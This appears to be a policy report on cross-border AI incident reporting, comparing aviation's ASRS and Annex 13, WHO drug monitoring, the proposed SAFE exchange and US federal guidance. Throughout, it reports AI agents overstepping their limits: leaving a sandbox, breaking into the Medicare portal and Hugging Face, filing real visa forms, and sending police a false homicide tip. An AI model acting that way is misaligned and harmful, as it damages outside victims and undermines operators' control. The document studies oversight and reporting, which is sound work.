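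It then made the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program's files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

OpenAI had recorded the break-in by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email until the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

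| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | Up to 54 | Nobody, as far as the documents show |
| August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 | OpenAI |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 | OpenAI and, from September 11, Services Australia |

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. His deputy, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company told the government, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

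A duty to notify Australia would have shortened only the second period. The first was longer, and OpenAI could have shortened it only by searching its traces sooner. Shortening the third would have required a contact address that somebody monitored. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that attackers now exploit a newly detected flaw within about 10 hours, down from two and a half years. If he is right, even the day and a half in the inbox gave attackers enough time to exploit a flaw.

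Annex 13 wouldn't have helped much with the notification, because it relies on the country where an accident happens to learn of it first and then tell the manufacturer's country. In the Medicare case the developer knew first, and Australia's own systems had detected nothing. An AI agreement would therefore also need to provide for warnings from the developer's country to the country where the developer's agent did the damage.

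Australia is trying to fix the problem with its own law. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, which asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour. HeadTopics reports that companies can expect some protection from penalties if they report in time. A Romanian news report, *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*, says OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament they support compulsory reporting of incidents caused by AI agents.

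Australia doesn't need a treaty to impose this duty on companies that do business there. But it published the review's recommendations and kept the findings secret. Another government with a similar statistics portal would have learned more from an explanation of why nobody noticed the agent than from the recommendations.

### How well countries follow the annexes

Aviation has the same difficulty, even with a treaty. Mark Searle, IATA's global director of safety, said in November 2026 that countries publish a final report for only about half of the accidents they investigate under Annex 13. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) reports that he sees no real improvement. China, for example, has not published a final report on the 2022 crash of a China Eastern flight.

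Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, said investigators usually blame missing reports on a shortage of expert staff. Some cases are also sensitive because investigators suspect that someone brought the aircraft down on purpose. A treaty can't supply experts or remove the embarrassment of such cases, and both problems would affect AI investigations at least as much.

Annex 13 is more useful than the 50% figure makes it look. An American investigator who takes part in a foreign inquiry can learn about a fault in a Boeing and warn the FAA long before the final report comes out. The annexes also give countries a standard to hold one another to. In 2021 the FAA decided that Mexico's aviation regulator didn't meet ICAO standards and barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. It didn't lift the restriction until 2023, after Mexico made changes. ICAO can't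 fine anyone, so much of the pressure to comply comes from countries that control access to a large market.

The treaty has contributed less to confidential reporting. NASA started ASRS 37 years before Annex 19, and about a dozen other countries have set up similar systems, such as Britain's CHIRP. These systems share experience through an informal group. Pilots are protected by national or EU law, such as the FAA's rule against using ASRS reports in enforcement, and Annex 19 can only press countries to pass such laws. A country that wants confidential reporting for AI could therefore start on its own.

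### Drug monitoring without an annex

Medicine has shared reports of drug side effects across borders for more than half a century without an equivalent of the aviation annexes. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies across many countries. In 1968, ten countries began pooling their reports through the World Health Organization (WHO). More than 150 countries now take part, and a centre in Uppsala, Sweden, maintains the database.

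A doctor who suspects that a drug has harmed a patient reports it to a national centre. The centre removes the patient's name and sends the report in a standard format to Uppsala, where analysts use signal detection to look for side effects. A pattern that is too weak to detect in one small country's reports may be detectable in the combined data. In the 1990s, regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States also agreed on a common electronic format and dictionary of medical terms without a treaty.

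This is good evidence that countries can pool reports voluntarily, but drug monitoring had advantages that AI lacks. Unlike a drug, a chatbot may not be the same in Kenya and Canada. National laws also require drug companies to report side effects, so the national centres had reports to send and WHO didn't have to persuade the companies itself.

Medicine does use a treaty for urgent warnings. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, a government must notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Governments have reasons to delay such warnings, since other countries may respond by restricting travel or trade. Reports of drug side effects are still useful months later, and a government risks little by sending them. Some AI incidents are urgent and others can wait. Governments could pool reports of wrong doses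 from AI systems much as they pool reports of side effects, but a warning that an AI agent has broken into a foreign server needs to arrive within hours.

### What a shared format can do

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared two public collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They shared only six fields: an identification number, a title, a description, a date, the system's developer, and its deployer. Those fields are enough to guess that two entries describe the same event, but not to tell whether two events have the same cause. The AI Incident Database had no field for the country, and AIAAIC had none for the people harmed.

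Agencies could fix much of this by agreeing on a few fields, including the model's exact version and an incident number that stays the same across databases. Dates also need care, because two databases that record only a local date could list one incident twice. When the agent broke into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in Canberra, it was still June 18 in California.

A better format can't make people report. In May 2024 AIAAIC listed 424 incidents linked only to the United States and 53 linked to China, a gap that probably reflects who was looking for incidents more than where AI fails. Four named people had submitted about half of the entries in the AI Incident Database, and most of its leading sources were American or European news outlets. WHO's database has national centres to collect reports in each country, and AI would need something similar.

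Sidhu and colleagues argue that countries can use several ways of classifying incidents at once but must eventually reconcile their definitions, because who has to report depends on the definition. This seems too strict for a shared database. Australia could require reports of misaligned behaviour while the EU required reports only of actual harm, and both could submit their reports in the same format. The database would need to show which rule applied to each report, or readers might mistake Australia's broader reporting for evidence that its AI was more dangerous.

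### What governments would have to agree on

Governments need a common definition of an incident before one can have a duty to warn another. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, thinks a likely trigger for the US-China channel is an AI agent that gets into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes both. A case like the break-in at Medicare would meet Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

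Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, since it can't pass on a warning it never received. The two governments would then have to agree on the threshold and find technical staff to run the channel.

Investigators also need an agreement between countries to get evidence held abroad. Australia can investigate its own server, but the agent's traces belong to an American company. An arrangement like Annex 13 could let Australia lead the investigation while an American official obtained the traces and commented on the draft report. This would be harder to apply to a chatbot that gave the wrong dose in 40 countries, because no country would be the obvious one to lead.

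If an American agency promised an engineer that nobody could use their confidential report in court, and then sent it to the Australian government, the promise wouldn't bind an Australian court. The receiving country would have to agree to protect the report as the sending country does, or the sender would have to remove anything that could expose the engineer. Triolo thinks the US-China channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

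A global treaty is unlikely soon. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine. But he had already agreed to exchange warnings with China, which suggests that he objects more to shared rules than to sharing information.

Smaller agreements could help a good deal. Aviation uses them too. In 2010 ICAO launched a confidential exchange of safety information, based on an agreement with IATA, the European Commission and the US Department of Transportation. Since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, an agreement between Australia and the United States would cover many of the agents most likely to cause the next Medicare case. It wouldn't cover a Chinese developer's agents, or a downloaded model that somebody runs in a third country.

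## Testing a proposed system built on the aviation model

Companies can share incident reports across borders without waiting for governments to agree, and in the summer of 2026 a group of them proposed a way to do it. The Open Secure AI Alliance formed on July 27, six days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. By August 4 it had grown from about two dozen members to more than 120, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). That day the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published a draft of the alliance's proposal, called SAFE, and invited comments. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting. SAFE was still open for comment in early September, according to the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*.

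The Linux Foundation explains that companies usually investigate AI security incidents internally, so other companies don't learn from them. It cites ASRS as an example of how an industry can learn together.

### What members would have to do

Under the draft rules that Axios describes, members would report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- It accessed or exploited somebody else's system without authorisation.
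- It breached confidential information.
- It kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission.

A member would have to report even if the model believed it was in a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 did. Members would also report some near misses. Krell, the security specialist quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, expects these to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes a story about an agent that tested a boundary and failed to get through.

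The deadlines below combine Axios' account with that of Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report, if security, the law and the investigation allow it |
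| 90 days | Report on the fix |

If these deadlines run from when a member learns of an incident, OpenAI would have had to send SAFE a confidential report on the Medicare break-in by August 18, 2026, more than three weeks before it told Australia. Google would have had to report Gemini's break-ins publicly by around the end of August, about three weeks before it confirmed them. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't joined the alliance when it published the draft.

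Members would also have to keep evidence. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* counts nine categories, including prompts, traces, permissions and the moments when a person approved an action. Including approvals is sensible because investigators need to know why nobody stopped an agent as well as what it did. TinyFish worries that SAFE won't see events that lack these records. That seems a little overstated, since the draft sets out what members must preserve, and SAFE could still accept a report with less. Still, SAFE's staff would find it easier to act on a developer's full trace than on a wiki moderator's account of strange posts.

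### SAFE and ASRS side by side

Wei and Heim identify seven choices that designers of an incident reporting system must make. The table applies them to ASRS and the SAFE draft.

| Design choice | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning, though some of the rules serve accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Individuals, mostly pilots, report to NASA | Organisations and independent researchers report to the exchange |
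| Type of incident | Safety | Security |
| How far the danger has gone | Hazards and near misses, but not accidents | Some near misses, and actual harm |
| Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary | Nobody has to join, but members agree to report |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | NASA, until it returns the strip | The exchange, and probably the public after 30 days |
| What happens afterwards | Alerts, a public database and a newsletter | Warnings, recommended controls and an update on the fix |

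SAFE differs from ASRS more than the comparison suggests. The Linux Foundation describes ASRS as a way to analyse and respond to flight accidents, but ASRS excludes accidents. Boitano's comparison with a flight recorder doesn't fit ASRS either, because ASRS relies on what people write. SAFE's timetable also looks more like a crash investigation's, since Annex 13 allows 30 days for a preliminary report. Its four business days match the time the SEC's 2023 rule gave listed companies to disclose a serious cyber incident.

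A system that combines crash investigation with cyber disclosure is reasonable for a break-in that has victims, but less suited to near misses, which a company can usually keep to itself. A SAFE member that reports a near miss might have to describe it in public a month later, whereas a pilot who writes to ASRS knows that NASA will never publish their name.

Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. They suggest a separate system for each. SAFE's drafters could do something similar by requiring public reports only when an incident affects outsiders and promising never to identify the source of a near miss. The deadline already allows exceptions, but a company deciding whether to report would want that promise.

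SAFE relies on organisations to send reports, which creates a different problem. A company's managers and lawyers will probably edit a report before sending it, and they may remove the engineer's explanation of why an alert seemed harmless. If the company decides not to report, the engineer doesn't seem to have another way to do so. In this respect SAFE is closer to the American patient safety organisations than to ASRS, but its members would have no legal privilege for what they send.

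### Who would receive the reports

In his CircleID article, Accascina writes that he trusted ASRS with his own mistake because NASA had no power to punish him and no commercial interest in the result. He calls the comparison between SAFE and ASRS sound but finds no equivalent of NASA in the draft. Participating organisations would run the exchange, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

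Accascina contributed to the US government's 1998 paper on managing internet names and addresses, which led to ICANN, a private organisation that coordinates them. He thinks SAFE could repeat a mistake from that period. He approves of private leadership because companies build faster than governments, but he says ICANN took about 20 years to gain the international legitimacy its job required. He wants bodies such as the OECD and UN agencies to help write SAFE's definitions and distribute its lessons from the start, but he would not give them a veto or access to confidential reports.

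This would help the lessons reach countries with few alliance members. It would do less to persuade a developer to report, because the OECD's help with definitions doesn't change who reads the report. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, CrowdStrike sells security software, and Amazon and Microsoft, which have contributed code to the alliance, build competing models. The Linux Foundation promises independent governance in which no single vendor controls the findings. For a developer to trust that promise, SAFE would need its own staff, with a duty not to show reports to the members.

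TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* points out that SAFE also offers no safe harbour. A member that followed the rules would preserve detailed evidence of its own failure and write a candid account of it, and a court could then order the member to hand over both.

According to Axios, the alliance expects companies to take part anyway, because the cybersecurity industry is used to sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback", but companies that had already joined were unlikely to object much. The information they are used to sharing is also about outside attackers, not their own models.

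Justin Philip Flores raised the problem of incentives in a comment on Accascina's article. He thought that pilots report because they get limited immunity, and that lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies the same after the summer's break-ins. He added that controllers can see aircraft without a report, while an AI oversight body that depends on volunteers has no similar leverage. He asked, "What can SAFE offer?" Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least offer a common record, "rather than no system at all".

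Flores probably overstates the importance of immunity, since Billings didn't think it was pilots' main reason for reporting, but he is right about the leverage. Accascina's reply is stronger than it may sound, because a common record doesn't have to begin with the frontier developers. The alliance's members include Visa, Capital One and Cloudflare, which are more likely to deploy AI agents or be harmed by them than to train the most capable ones. If five members reported the same odd probing of their servers in one week, SAFE could warn the rest without knowing whose agents were responsible, though it would still need the developer to explain why the agents did it.

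### Reporting to the government instead

Governments have more leverage over developers because they can make reporting compulsory. GovAI's September brief makes seven recommendations for improving the reporting systems in the EU and American states:

- Require companies to report near misses as well as harm.
- Cover what models do in training, evaluation and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
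- Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
- Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
- Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports.
- Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Several of these would fill gaps in SAFE. With better attribution, Hugging Face might have learned within hours whose agents had attacked it, though someone running a downloaded model could remove any identifying mark. An independent investigation wouldn't depend on an invitation, as METR's visit to OpenAI did. GovAI notes that even the EU doesn't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

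The recommendations also bring back the conflict between learning and accountability, because the same authority would seek a candid account from a company and check whether it had fixed its mistake. Safe harbours might ease that conflict, but it makes sense to test them in a pilot first because no one knows much about what would persuade an AI company to be candid.

### Twenty visa applications

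In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a case that shows how reporting to the government might work. It had told a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised. Anthropic itself had reported the episode to the government.

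The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. It isn't clear what would happen to a developer that didn't comply. At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior official in the Department of War, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government.

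The next day, the federal standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance for companies that train and test advanced agents. Its ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, at the reporting stage companies should send CISA any reports the law already requires, voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about other incidents and near misses, and share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

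The guidance's main contribution is its definition of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the explicit or implicit limits or safeguards its operator set. According to Hoefer, an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. OpenAI needed a rule like this in May, when its agents first left their sandbox.

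National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the definition excludes an agent that an attacker has tricked into misbehaving, because the agencies treat it as having followed the attacker's instructions. The table shows how this definition and SAFE's draft rules apply to some cases.

| Event | Reportable under SAFE's draft? | A federal control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
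| Agents leave one another notes on an internal server | Perhaps, as a near miss | Probably, if the notes are significant enough |
| A model files visa forms on a live website | Unclear, since anyone may use the site | Yes |
| An attacker tricks an agent into leaking customers' data | Yes | No, though it may be a cybersecurity incident |
| A chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose | No | No |

The federal definition works better than SAFE's for agents that exceed their limits, because it doesn't depend on whether they entered somebody else's system. But each company must decide for itself which events are "significant". Neither approach covers harmful advice. NIST may eventually address this gap. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering adding a section on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions to its main guide to handling incidents.

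The guidance could also prevent some failures. It advises companies to restart tests only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. If OpenAI had followed that advice, its leaders would have had to approve restarting the cyber evaluations on July 7, days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

An executive at the security company Mitiga complains in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance is written for developers and neglects the organisations their agents harm. He counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and says about half the actions reached an outside party. His criticism is mostly fair, though the guidance does advise developers to set up channels for receiving reports, which a wiki moderator could have used to report strange posts.

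Another case Anthropic disclosed shows why prompt reporting isn't enough. On July 18, one of its models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic took 72 days to notice, then told the police in early October. The immediate disclosure the White House demands would have shortened only the few days between Anthropic noticing the tip and telling the police.

### Whether developers would be candid with the government

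Of the three agencies, NIST comes closest to NASA's role, because it writes standards and doesn't fine companies. But the guidance also directs reports to the NSA, an intelligence agency, and an official at the Department of War is designing the White House process. A developer might reasonably want to know who else in the government would read its report. Hoefer warns that prosecutors, regulators and people suing a developer could use a candid AI report to establish what the developer knew and when.

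After Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into other organisations, members of Congress sent it a list of questions. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar repeated some that Anthropic's first reply hadn't addressed. The members asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, its testing partner, had noticed unusual activity before July 23, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. ASRS analysts would ask much the same questions, but in private. Congress has good reason to ask about such break-ins publicly, but a company that expects public questions will be more careful about what it puts in its next report.

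The visa case was a weak test of candour because the victim was the government, and Anthropic could hardly have warned the State Department without disclosing what its model had done. A near miss inside Anthropic's own network would be a better test, since the company could keep it secret at little risk.

If both approaches go ahead, deployers and victims will probably report mostly to SAFE, and frontier developers to the government. Under that split, Hugging Face would have told SAFE in July that unknown agents had attacked it, and OpenAI would have told NIST that its agents had escaped. SAFE and NIST would need to exchange at least the times and targets of attacks, or neither would know that the two reports described the same event.
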